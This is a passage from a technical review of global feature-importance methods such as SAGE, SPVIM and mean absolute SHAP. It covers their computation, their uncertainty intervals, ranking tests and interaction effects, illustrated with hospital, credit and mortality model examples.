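They mainly tested whether the total importance of the features in a subset predicts how well a model can do with that subset. For each dataset they drew 5,000 random subsets (1,500 for MNIST), trained a new model on each, and correlated the models' performance with the total importance of their features. They compared SAGE with several simpler measures. A permutation test measures how much the loss rises when one column is shuffled. Feature ablation retrains the model without one feature, and univariate prediction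 trains a model on one feature alone.

| Correlation with retrained performance | Bank | Bikes | Credit | Breast cancer | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation test | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Univariate prediction | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |
| Feature ablation | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | −0.037 | −0.454 |

Ablation fails badly on three datasets, presumably because a retrained model can replace almost any single pixel or gene with others. But SAGE beats the permutation test by at most 0.003, and is slightly behind it on the credit data. These results are good evidence against ablation but weak evidence for preferring SAGE to the permutation test. They also don't show whether SAGE beats mean absolute SHAP, which wasn't tested.

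SAGE did better in a second test on MNIST, which retrained models on only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. It was the best method for finding important pixels, while univariate prediction was the best for finding unimportant ones. In the breast cancer model, the highest-ranked gene was BCL11A, which has a known link to a particularly aggressive form of the disease.

In another experiment, Covert and colleagues used SAGE to find corrupted features. They made three faulty test sets from the bank data, each with one error. In one, every month was off by one, and in the other two, call duration was in seconds or hours instead of the minutes the model expected. The SAGE value of month was much lower than on clean data, and the change in the value of call duration was also easy to see. The demonstration is convincing, but the case was fairly easy because each error was large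 enough to lower overall accuracy, so an analyst would already have known that something was wrong.

Computing SAGE values doesn't require an accurate attribution for any single instance. The algorithm repeatedly draws an instance and a random order of features, records how much the loss falls as each feature is added, and averages the results. Explaining every instance separately and then averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. The comparison is slightly unfair because the slower method also produces usable explanations of single instances.

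### Finding faults in a hospital model

Loss attributions are perhaps most useful for monitoring a model after deployment, when a fault may not show in the overall loss. Lundberg and colleagues tried this before SAGE existed, with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, which helps hospitals schedule their operating rooms. The data covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features. They trained the model on the first year and treated the next three years as deployment.

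They plotted the model's squared error over time, smoothed over the nearest 1,000 procedures, and next to it the loss attributions of single features. Their signs are the reverse of SAGE's, so a negative value means that a feature lowers the loss. They describe three problems:

- *Swapped rooms.* Two-thirds of the way through, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error showed nothing unusual, because few procedures take place in those rooms. The attribution for room 6 jumped from negative to positive at the moment of the swap.
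- *A blank field.* The attribution for general anaesthesia spiked early in the deployment. The researchers found that a configuration error at one hospital had broken the link that filled in the type of anaesthesia, so the field was blank for some procedures. Nobody had noticed this while cleaning the data.
- *A drifting feature.* One feature records whether the patient is having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat. It lowered the loss at first, became less useful over time, and ended up raising the loss. The hospital had introduced faster catheters and specialized staff, so these procedures no longer took as long as they had in the training year.

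Monitoring the features themselves could easily have missed the first and third problems. If two rooms are equally busy, swapping their labels leaves the statistics of both features unchanged. In the third problem, the feature was recorded correctly throughout, and only its relation to the outcome changed.

The two unplanned discoveries are the best evidence in the study, since the researchers knew where to look for the swapped rooms. The study doesn't establish how many false alarms to expect. With 2,185 curves to watch, some will jump by chance. The method also needs the true outcomes, which take hours for a surgical procedure but could take years for a loan default. Until then, the bank can only track attributions of the output.

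Some models keep learning after deployment, so both the model and the data change. Recomputing SAGE over a recent window of data is slow. A long window also includes outdated instances, and a short one gives noisy estimates. *iSAGE* replaces the window with a running average:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · latest loss reduction

Older instances therefore get less and less weight, and a larger α makes their weight shrink faster. The weights are the same for every feature, so linearity still applies. The running average estimates the Shapley values of a game in which recent instances and recent versions of the model have the most weight.

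### The model's accuracy and the best possible accuracy

SAGE keeps one fitted model and hides features from it, while another approach trains a new model for every subset of features. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines v(S) as the best accuracy any model could achieve with the features in S. It calls the Shapley values of this game SPVIM (Shapley population variable importance measure).

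The two methods answer different questions. SAGE measures how much each feature contributes to the accuracy of this particular model. SPVIM measures how much each feature could contribute to predicting the outcome in the population, whatever the model. Two small examples with independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, show the difference for squared loss:

| True outcome | Model | Mean absolute SHAP (x1, x2) | SAGE (x1, x2) | SPVIM (x1, x2) |
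|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 + x2 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only SAGE shows that the model in the first row misuses x2, and only SPVIM shows that x2 would be worth using in the second. Someone debugging a model needs SAGE, and someone deciding which measurements to collect in the next study needs SPVIM.

Training a model for each of the 2ᵖ subsets of p features is usually impossible, so Williamson and Feng draw subsets at random. They prove that the number of draws only has to grow in proportion to the number of training instances. Most draws are very small or very large subsets, so the same subsets come up often and the number of models to train stays manageable.

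They applied the method to 4,000 records of patients in intensive care, with 37 features and death in hospital as the outcome. They trained models on only 119 distinct subsets of the features, which took two hours. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Because AUC compares pairs of patients, this SPVIM is not an average of attributions for single patients, and linearity over instances doesn't apply.

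Williamson and Feng ran the analysis twice, once with boosted trees and once with neural networks, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP. They conclude that SHAP values are poor proxies for importance in the population, and this seems right. The low agreement isn't a defect in SHAP values as descriptions of a model, however, because two models can rely on different features and predict about equally well, and then their SHAP rankings ought to differ.

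SAGE can be used in place of SPVIM if the fitted model is good enough. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, note that under squared loss, conditional SAGE values approach the population values as the model approaches the best possible one. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that the main source of error is the model's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss, so improving the model helps much more than adding test data. The paper therefore recommends averaging several models and explaining the averaged model. Averaging the models' separate SAGE values gives a different answer, because a loss isn't linear in the prediction.

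Even the population values give credit to features that add nothing once the other features are known. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is the product of two independent normal features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z. If Q has a correlation of 0.8 with Z, it gets about 11% of the explainable variance, because it helps predict the outcome when W is known and Z is not. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* objects to Shapley-based measures for giving this kind of credit. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply that the credit isn't an error. Q would be useful to a hospital that can't measure Z, for example.

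The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) computes SAGE with independent or conditional draws and offers several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. In Python, the original sage package has no dedicated option for conditional draws, but fippy supports both kinds. For SPVIM, the vimp package retrains models for each subset.

The R package can also retrain the model on different samples of the data and average the resulting importance values. The average measures how much models of a given type tend to rely on a feature when trained on this much data, which Burk and colleagues call learner importance. An analyst who reports SAGE values should therefore state whether they describe one model or a type of model, and how the software filled in the unknown features.

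## Computing the averages and stating their uncertainty

The four-case example has two features and four instances, so an analyst can work out its averages exactly. With a real model, the explained instances are a sample and there are usually too many feature subsets to go through, so the averages are estimates. Computing them takes six steps:

1. *Fix the output scale.* Anyone who wants to report probabilities has to explain probabilities, not log-odds.
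2. *Draw the explained sample and the background data.* Each should be a random draw from the group that it represents in the conclusion.
3. *Compute the attributions*, exactly for trees and by sampling for most other models.
4. *Average each column*, with the same weights for every feature.
5. *Check the sum rule.* The signed averages should add up to the sample's mean prediction minus the base value.
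6. *Report an interval for each average*, and state which errors it covers.

For step 3, Chen and colleagues distinguish algorithms for particular kinds of model, which are much faster, from algorithms that work with any model but give a slightly different answer on each run. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP are both of the second kind. Shapley sampling draws random feature subsets and averages what a feature adds to them. KernelSHAP evaluates the model on random subsets, fits a weighted linear regression to the results, and uses the coefficients as the attributions of all features at once.

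The check in step 5 catches mistakes such as a base value on the wrong scale, but it doesn't measure how precise the attributions are. Even if the software adds the features in only one random order, their contributions sum to the correct total. KernelSHAP's attributions also sum correctly, however imprecise they are, because it constrains its regression to satisfy the sum rule.

### Sampling the averaged game directly

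An analyst can get a signed average by explaining many instances one by one and averaging the results, or by estimating the Shapley values of the averaged game directly, as SAGE's algorithm does. Both methods give the same number by linearity, but direct sampling reaches a given precision with fewer draws.

In the two cases with x1 = 1, x1 adds 3.5 or 5 in case (1,1) and 3.5 or 2 in case (1,0), depending on the order. One random draw therefore has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1.125, half from the choice of instance and half from the order. With 1,000 draws, each on a newly drawn instance, the average has a standard error of 0.034. If the analyst instead draws 20 instances and tries 50 orders on each, the individual attributions are precise, but the standard error of the average is 0.17.

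In general, with N draws and k orders per instance, the variance of the average is

(k·B + W) / N

where B is the variance of the attributions between instances and W is the variance between orders within an instance. It is smallest when k is 1. Covert and colleagues found that the saving in model evaluations roughly matched the number of instances in the dataset. Mean absolute SHAP can't be sampled this way, because the analyst needs each instance's attribution before removing its sign.

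Covert and colleagues also prove that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of draws. The algorithm can therefore estimate its own standard errors as it runs. They suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SAGE values. In the four-case example the values are 13.375 and 3.375, so the limit is 0.1. A single draw for x1 has a standard deviation of about 12.9, so reaching the limit takes about 16,700 draws, and halving the limit would take four times as many. Because the limit rises with the largest value, one dominant feature can make the algorithm stop before it has separated the features with small values.

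Loss-based values also need a correction for bias, because the loss depends on the model's expected output, which the software estimates from a limited number of draws of the unknown features. In case (1,1) with only x1 known, the output is 14 or 20, its mean is 17, and the squared loss is 9. If the software estimates the mean from 20 draws, the squared loss is 9.45 on average, because it includes the variance of the estimated mean. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves, computing the error with each half, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. The halves are independent, so the product is 9 on average. When the loss measures distance from the model's own output, as in that paper, the uncorrected bias inflates every feature's importance by 5% with 20 draws.

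### When exact values are feasible

Marzouk and colleagues classify models by whether a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, can compute exact SHAP values. Their global interventional and conditional values are always zero, as shown earlier, but their results for single instances also apply to averages. If computing the SHAP values for each row of a table takes polynomial time, so does computing any average of them over the table, signed or absolute.

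| Model | One fixed reference row | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard unless the features are independent |
| Weighted automata | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard unless the features are independent |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |
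| Recurrent networks with ReLU units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

(A weighted automaton processes a sequence by multiplying one matrix per symbol. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless some widely believed conjectures of computer science are false.)

Shapley values are easy to compute for sums of trees because each leaf defines a simple game. For one instance and one background row, the mixed row reaches a given leaf only if a specific set of a features comes from the instance and another set of b features comes from the background. If features switch from their background values to their instance values in a random order, each of the a features completes this combination with probability (a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!, and each of the b features breaks it with probability a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. The software multiplies these probabilities by the leaf's value and, by linearity, sums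 the results over leaves and trees and averages them over the background rows.

This makes the output scale matter for computation too, because the log-odds of an XGBoost classifier are a sum over trees, while the class that most trees vote for is not. To show that SHAP values are hard to compute for voting ensembles, Marzouk and colleagues start from a standard logic puzzle, which is to decide whether any assignment of yes and no to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. They build one tree per condition and add enough always-no trees that the majority vote is yes only if every condition holds and an extra feature is switched on. They explain the instance with every feature at "yes" against a reference row with every feature at "no", so that the subsets of features correspond to the possible assignments. The extra feature gets a positive attribution exactly when the puzzle has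 a solution, so a fast algorithm for SHAP values would also solve the puzzle quickly.

These results concern exact values in the worst case. For the hard models, analysts can still estimate interventional values by sampling.

### Four sources of error

An average of SHAP values can be off for four reasons, each of which shrinks with a different kind of effort:

- *Instances.* Another explained sample would give another average. Explaining more instances reduces this error.
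- *Background data.* Another set of background rows would give another base value and other attributions. More background rows reduce this error.
- *Feature subsets.* Sampling algorithms try only some of the subsets or orders. More draws reduce this error, and exact algorithms don't have it.
- *The fitted model.* Training on other data, or with another random seed, would produce another model with other attributions. More computation on the same model has no effect on this.

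Explaining more instances doesn't reduce the background error, because all the instances share the same background rows. For example, suppose a linear model has a feature with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 instances are explained using 100 background rows. The standard error of the feature's signed average is 0.10, almost all of it from the background. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the feature's attributions divided by the square root of the number of instances, leaves this error out and gives 0.01, so its interval is ten times too narrow.

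For signed averages of interventional values, analysts can measure the error from sampling the background rows without extra computation. They divide the rows into ten equal batches and compute the average against each batch. The mean of the ten results is the average against the whole background, and their standard deviation divided by √10 is its standard error from background sampling.

Whether the error from the fitted model matters depends on the question. A bank can ignore it when auditing the model it uses, but a researcher who wants to learn about loan defaults can't. Retraining the model on resampled data at least shows the researcher how much the averages vary.

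### How noise inflates absolute values

Sampling noise in individual attributions does little harm to a signed average, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But noise inflates an average of absolute values, and in a bar chart of these averages it mainly lengthens the shortest bars. Suppose the error in an estimated attribution is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The estimate's average absolute value is then √(2/π)·s, or about 0.8·s, if the true attribution is 0, 1.17·s if it is s, and 2.02·s if it is 2·s.

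Explaining more instances doesn't help. With s = 0.5 and 1,000 instances, a feature whose true attributions are all zero gets a bar of about 0.40. The usual formula gives a narrow 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.42, which excludes the true value of zero.

This problem does not always affect a feature that the model never uses. If the software switches one feature at a time and keeps the rest of the row fixed, switching an unused feature does not change the output at all in any draw. KernelSHAP can still give such a feature a nonzero value, because it estimates all the coefficients together.

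The direct remedy is to use more draws per instance. Quadrupling the number of draws halves s. For mean squared SHAP, noise adds s² to the mean square. The analyst can avoid this by explaining each instance twice with independent draws and multiplying the two attributions instead of squaring one, as with the squared loss above. Absolute values have no equally simple correction.

### Mean absolute SHAP in the population

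Even perfectly computed attributions describe one fitted model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, estimate what these measures would be for the true relation between the features and the outcome. Write μ₀(x) for the true mean outcome given features x, and φ(x) for a feature's interventional SHAP value when μ₀ is the model. Their target is

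θ_p = E|φ(X)|^p

which is mean absolute SHAP for p = 1 and mean squared SHAP for p = 2.

The plug-in estimate is the average of |φ̂|^p, where φ̂ denotes the attributions computed from a trained model μ̂. Errors in the model carry over to this estimate. Suppose p is 2 and the model understates every effect by 10%, as heavily regularized models might. Then φ̂ is 0.9·φ, and the plug-in estimate is 0.81·θ, or 19% too low. A larger test set doesn't reduce this error. More training data would, but the model's error would have to shrink faster than 1/√n to become negligible next to the sampling error, which is generally impossible.

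Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add two corrections. For a pair of rows, (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), they compute

|φ̂(X)|^p + γ(X)·[ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α(X′)·[Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

and then average over all pairs. Here ψ(X, X′) is the feature's attribution in the fitted model when X is explained against the single background row X′. The factor γ is the derivative of |φ|^p, which is 2·φ̂ for p = 2, and it converts an error in the attribution into an error in its power.

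The term with γ corrects for any difference between φ̂ and the fitted model's actual attributions, which arises when φ̂ comes from a separate model trained to predict them. In the example, this term averages zero. The term with α compares the fitted model with real outcomes. Its weights convert prediction errors into their effect on the target. If the weights are correct, the term adds 2 · 0.9φ · 0.1φ = 0.18·φ² on average, which brings the total to 0.99·θ. The error falls from 19% to 1%, and 1% is the square of the model's 10% error.

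The corrections leave only squares and products of the errors in the fitted parts, so these parts can be much less accurate than they could be without the corrections. For p ≥ 2, the error in φ̂ only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), provided the other products of errors also become negligible.

SHAP runs the model on mixed rows, but only real rows have outcomes. The weights α therefore depend on how common each real row would be among the mixed ones. If mixing produces rows that can't exist, such as husbands who have never married, there are no real outcomes for correcting the model's errors on them, and the method's assumptions fail.

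#### Smoothing the corner at zero

The most popular measure, mean absolute SHAP, is the hardest case. The absolute value has a corner at zero, where its derivative jumps from −1 to 1. If an attribution is close to zero, a tiny error in φ̂ can reverse the sign of the correction. Such attributions are common, because many features have almost no effect on many people. Every power below 2 has a similar problem, because its second derivative doesn't exist at zero.

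For p = 1, Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with |φ|·tanh(β·|φ|), which is 0 at zero, close to β·φ² nearby, and almost equal to |φ| further away. A larger β makes the function follow the absolute value more closely but bend more sharply at zero. As the number of rows n grows, β must therefore grow more slowly than √n and, if attributions don't pile up unusually close to zero, faster than n^(1/4). With 10,000 rows, √n is 100 and n^(1/4) is 10, but the theory only gives growth rates, so it doesn't determine which β an analyst should use.

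If a feature has no effect, the normal approximation behind the confidence interval fails. One suggested remedy is to set a minimum standard error, which makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow.

Their simulations test a related method for learning the function φ, so they don't show how often the intervals contain the true value in samples of realistic size. They generated data from a known nonlinear formula with five correlated features and trained neural networks on 500 to 20,000 rows. As the sample grew, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 to 0.141 for the corrected method and from 1.745 to 0.288 for an uncorrected one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the correction, because the corrected method trained both of its networks on all the data, while the uncorrected method divided the data between its two networks. The paper does report that the correction consistently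 improved accuracy.

### Intervals for a fitted model with correlated features

*Semiparametric Inference*, from September 2026, provides confidence intervals for a given model's conditional SAGE values. It first estimates how the features depend on each other, so that it can draw the unknown features conditional on the known ones. It divides the instances into three groups and estimates the dependence for each group from the other two, so that no instance influences the values drawn for it. The standard error is the standard deviation of the instances' loss attributions divided by √n.

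With five independent features and 500 instances, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of 100 simulations, depending on the feature. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%. In a further test at this correlation, raising the number of instances from 500 to 2,000 lowered coverage for one of them from 76% to 46%. The estimated standard error fell from 0.29 to 0.15, but the actual spread of the estimates fell only from 0.51 to 0.46.

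The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are almost identical. The sampling of feature orders seems a more likely cause, because the estimator as written uses the same 30 random orders for every instance. The simulated model is 2·x1 + x2 + x3, and x1 accounts for 8.41 units of variance if it comes before x2 but only 0.76 if it comes after. If each of the three groups has its own 30 orders, chance variation in how often x1 comes before x2 adds a standard error of about 0.40, however many instances there are. Together with the estimated standard errors, this predicts a spread of 0.50 with 500 instances and 0.43 with 2,000, close to the spreads the paper reports.

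If this is right, drawing new orders for every instance would largely solve the problem. The paper tested more orders, but only with independent features, where the order makes no difference in this model. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, it instead recommends reporting one importance for the group of correlated features, or estimating the standard error by bootstrapping.

The accuracy of the intervals also depends on how well the method describes the relationship between features. When two features were linked mainly through their low values but the method assumed a normal pattern, coverage was 80% and 88%.

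### What each interval is about

| Interval | Source of variation it covers | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Covert and colleagues' interval for SAGE | The algorithm's random draws | The fitted model on this dataset |
| Standard error of a column of exact attributions | Instances | The fitted model in the population, with this background |
| *Semiparametric Inference* | Instances | The fitted model in the population |
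| Whitehouse and colleagues | Instances and their outcomes | The true relation between features and outcome |

Running SAGE long enough makes its interval as narrow as the analyst likes, even on a small dataset. If the algorithm takes 100,000 draws from 500 instances, and half of the variance of a draw comes from the choice of instance, the error from having only 500 instances is ten times the reported standard error. An analyst who wants to generalize beyond the dataset has to resample the instances as well.

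### Testing whether a ranking is stable

Many readers care more about the order of the features than about their values, and an interval that excludes zero doesn't establish that order. In a model of concrete strength, *Semiparametric Inference* found that all eight features had importance scores clearly above zero. But coarse aggregate scored 7.7 with a standard error of 1.5, and ash scored 5.3 with a standard error of 1.3. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so another sample could easily reverse their order.

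Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, propose tests of whether features are ranked in the right order. The importance of the feature that comes first in a noisy list has probably been overestimated, so an ordinary test of whether it beats the runner-up is too lenient. Their test accounts for the feature having been chosen because it came first. In the simplest case, the gap between the top two must exceed 1.96 times its standard error at the 5% level, instead of the 1.64 required by an ordinary one-sided test. If the first feature passes, the procedure tests the second against everything below it, and continues down the list until a test fails. Another version tests only whether the right K features are at the top, in any order.

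They tried the tests on SHAP values for single predictions by neural networks, using five datasets with 30 inputs each and 50 runs per input. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level. On German credit data, even the top feature failed the test at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. This instability comes only from sampling subsets, since the model and the input were the same in every run.

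The natural response to a failed test is to keep sampling until it succeeds, but repeated testing produces too many false successes. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms avoids this by discarding the estimates of the two features it can't separate and drawing new ones. The number of draws for each feature is

n = (1.96 / gap)² · (sᵢ² + sⱼ²)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the standard deviations of single draws. If both are 1 and the gap is 0.1, this gives about 770 draws. A gap half as large needs four times as many.

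The tests also apply to global scores, but they assume that the scores are unbiased and independent. Mean absolute SHAP computed from noisy attributions is biased upwards, most strongly for small attributions, and two features' averages over the same instances are usually correlated. An analyst can remove or reduce the bias by computing the attributions exactly or almost exactly. To compare two features chosen in advance, the analyst can then subtract one's absolute attribution from the other's in each instance and calculate the standard error of the mean difference, which accounts for the correlation.

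## Checking what a single average hides

In the four-case example, the attributions of x2 average zero over the two cases with x1 = 1, although x2 moves each prediction by 2.25. An analyst who reports only this average hides the fact that x2 determines whether the output is 14 or 20.

### Why attributions cancel

Attributions can cancel just because a feature takes different values. x2 is 1 in one of these two cases and 0 in the other, so it raises one prediction and lowers the other. The same thing happens in a model without interactions, such as 8.5 + 7·x1 + 3·x2, where the attributions of x2 are 1.5 and −1.5. The analyst can avoid this kind of cancellation by averaging separately for each value of the feature.

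Interactions cause more trouble, because they make a feature's attribution depend on other features even when its own value stays the same. When x2 is 1, its attribution is 2.25 if x1 is 1 and 0.75 if x1 is 0. The average, 1.5, is x2's main effect but not its attribution in either case.

Averaging can cancel a feature's attributions completely. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x1 is normally distributed around 0 and x2 is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The output rises by 3 per unit of x1 when x2 is 1 and falls by 3 when x2 is −1, so the attributions to x1 average zero at every value of x1.

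*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem aggregation bias and illustrates it with a model of bike rentals. The hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and other days, but a curve averaged over all days hides the difference.

### Rare effects and subgroups in a mortality model

An average can also hide a feature that matters a great deal for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues found many such features in a model of mortality. They trained boosted trees on data from 14,407 people examined in a US health survey in the early 1970s, using 79 features per person to predict the risk of death over the next twenty years.

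The paper's plot of every attribution has one row of dots per feature. Many medical tests with short bars in the bar chart had a long tail of dots on the right, because the test result barely changed the predicted risk for most people but raised it greatly for a few. These rare large effects always increased the predicted risk. The paper's explanation is that there are many ways to die unusually early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live unusually long.

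The bars are even more misleading because the model's output is the logarithm of the risk. An abnormal test result that adds 2 to the output for 1% of people multiplies their predicted risk by more than seven, yet the test's mean absolute SHAP value can be as low as 0.04.

The same measurement also affects the model's prediction differently in different people. A systolic blood pressure of 180, which many people in the survey had, raised the predicted risk more for the young than for the old. The average attribution for a reading of 180 is therefore too low for a young patient and too high for an old one.

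### Four rankings instead of one

If one ranking hides so much, would several rankings help? Okeson and colleagues tried this with two models. One predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and the other predicts the risk of death from the same health survey. They ranked the features of each model by four statistics:

| Statistic | Calculation | What it can miss |
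|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Mean size of the attributions | Whether the effect is common or rare |
| Range | Highest attribution minus lowest | How many instances have large attributions |
| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | Effects in fewer than 5% of instances |
| Frequency in the top three | Share of instances in which the feature has one of the three largest attributions | How large the effect is |

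Age ranked first in both models by mean absolute value, but the ranking of the features below it depended on the statistic used. In the income model, capital gain ranked third with a mean absolute value of 0.73, while hours worked per week had 0.43. Yet capital gain was among the top three features for 20% of people, and hours worked for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count had a large typical range, so outliers probably explain the red count's position.

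They then studied how developers use such rankings. Of the ten developers they had interviewed about their working habits, seven agreed to a second interview of about an hour. Each developer looked at one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Each time, the developer described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and how they would start debugging it.

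With the usual ranking, most of the seven developers described the model through a handful of top features. They became less sure of their answers when they had four rankings, and one no longer knew which to trust. Five of the seven looked into features on which the rankings disagreed. One worked out that outliers caused capital gain's high rank. Another noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible and suggests missing or mistyped values. The most common complaint was that comparing rankings takes time.

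The study included only seven developers, all experienced with such tools, so it is too small to show how common these reactions are. All of them saw the usual ranking first, and a second look might have made them more cautious even without new rankings. The study also didn't measure whether their answers became more accurate, and being less certain is only an improvement for someone who was too certain before. However, both rounds included plots of every attribution, so the developers could have seen the outliers from the start, yet most of them still relied on the bar chart.

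### Averaging by feature value

A plot of every attribution loses nothing, but few people will study hundreds of them. It also shows only that a feature's effect varies, not why. A SHAP dependence plot is more informative. It plots a feature's attribution against its value, with one dot per instance. If dots at the same value have different heights, the feature interacts with others (or, with conditional SHAP, may merely depend on them). Colouring the dots by a second feature can reveal which one is responsible. In the mortality model, colouring by age revealed the pattern in blood pressure. But Herbinger and colleagues warn that such patterns are hard to see when the interactions are complex.

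The analyst can condense a dependence plot into a curve by averaging the attributions at each value of the feature. In the four-case example, the curve for x1 goes from −3.5 to 3.5, and the curve for x2 from −1.5 to 1.5. These curves are the features' main effects, as they are for any model with independent features, because every interaction averages to zero over the other features.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much of a model such curves retain. For each feature, they sorted the instances into 20 bins by feature value, averaged the SHAP values in each bin and joined the averages with straight lines. To predict the model's output for a new instance, they read each curve at the instance's value for that feature and added the readings to a constant. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variance in the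 model's output on new data that the predictions account for.

For the four cases, this procedure predicts 18.5, 15.5, 11.5 and 8.5, while the true outputs are 20, 14, 10 and 10. Each prediction is off by 1.5, the size of the interaction, and R² is 1 − 2.25/16.75, or 0.87.

They compared SHAP with three other ways to produce curves. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets the feature to a given value in every row and averages the model's outputs. Accumulated local effects (ALE) measure how the output changes across one narrow interval of the feature after another, using only the instances in that interval, and add up the changes. LIME fits a small linear model around each instance. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer also binned the model's own predictions by feature value, with no explanation method involved. These are the average scores over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model:

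| Source of the curves | Curves added as they are | Each curve rescaled to fit best |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Binned predictions (control) | not reported | 0.781 |

The score depends on the content of the curves. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled each SHAP curve's values, the score fell from 0.798 to −0.416, much worse than always predicting the mean. But the control scores 0.781 without any attributions, only 0.042 below SHAP's 0.823. Most of SHAP's score therefore seems to come from the average prediction at each feature value, which an analyst can calculate without Shapley values.

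SHAP's lead over PDP also depends on the data. Without rescaling, SHAP was better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features depend on each other. It was slightly worse on all five simulated datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. This is expected in theory, because with independent features PDP computes the main effects directly, while SHAP estimates the same curves with more noise. The averages leave out a real dataset on which PDP had failed badly for one kind of model, so they probably overstate PDP's performance.

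The test is better evidence about averaging by feature value than about SHAP. It didn't include a single average per feature, but the score for that can be calculated. The signed averages over the whole dataset are all zero, so they can reproduce only the mean prediction, which gives an R² of 0. Mean absolute values can't predict anything, because they have no direction. Replacing each feature's single average with a curve of 20 points therefore recovers about four fifths of the variance.

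The missing fifth is partly due to the format, because curves for single features can't express interactions and a method therefore gets no credit for detecting them. On the classification datasets, the SHAP curves predicted the true outcomes with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the original models. A model built from one curve per feature and fitted directly to the outcomes reached 0.900. Someone who plans to read only the curves might therefore do just as well to use such a model instead, since its curves would describe it completely.

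### Separating interactions from main effects

To see what the curves leave out, Lundberg and colleagues split each attribution into the feature's main effect and a share of its interaction with each other feature. They call the results SHAP interaction values. In the four-case example, these are the main effects and the interaction from the first section.

In the mortality model, this revealed a pattern that the ordinary attributions had hidden. Being male raised the predicted risk at every age, but the gap between men and women was largest at about 60. The paper suggests that heart disease in men may be the reason. In a second model, which predicts kidney failure, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more if the patient also had high blood urea nitrogen. The paper takes this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up the loss of kidney function, although the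 interaction only describes the model.

Interaction values give the reader many more results to inspect. With 79 features there are 3,081 pairs, and with the kidney model's 333 features there are 55,278. They can also be slow to compute. The algorithm for trees is fast, but the paper estimates that methods for arbitrary models would have needed almost two days of processor time for the kidney model's ordinary attributions and more than three years for its interaction values.

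Interaction values can also cancel. In the two cases with x1 = 1, they are 1.5 and −1.5, so their average is zero, and the analyst again needs a plot or absolute values.

The H-statistic can help decide which features are worth this effort. It estimates the share of the output's variance that comes from a feature's interactions with all the other features. In the four-case example, the share is 2.25/16.75, or 13%, for both features. As Herbinger and colleagues point out, there is no agreed threshold for a high value, so the statistic is more useful for ranking features than for declaring a model free of interactions.

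### Grouping instances before averaging

An analyst can also keep the averages but choose better groups. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the people in the mortality study by their attributions instead of their feature values, which grouped people who had similar risks for similar reasons. Attributions all have the same units, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how many years of age equal a kilogram of weight, and features with little effect on the prediction have little effect on the clusters.

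By linearity, the average attributions of a cluster are still Shapley values. But clusters formed from attributions will have different average attributions even if there are no real subgroups, so the differences alone don't show that subgroups exist. There is also no simple rule for which data points belong to a cluster.

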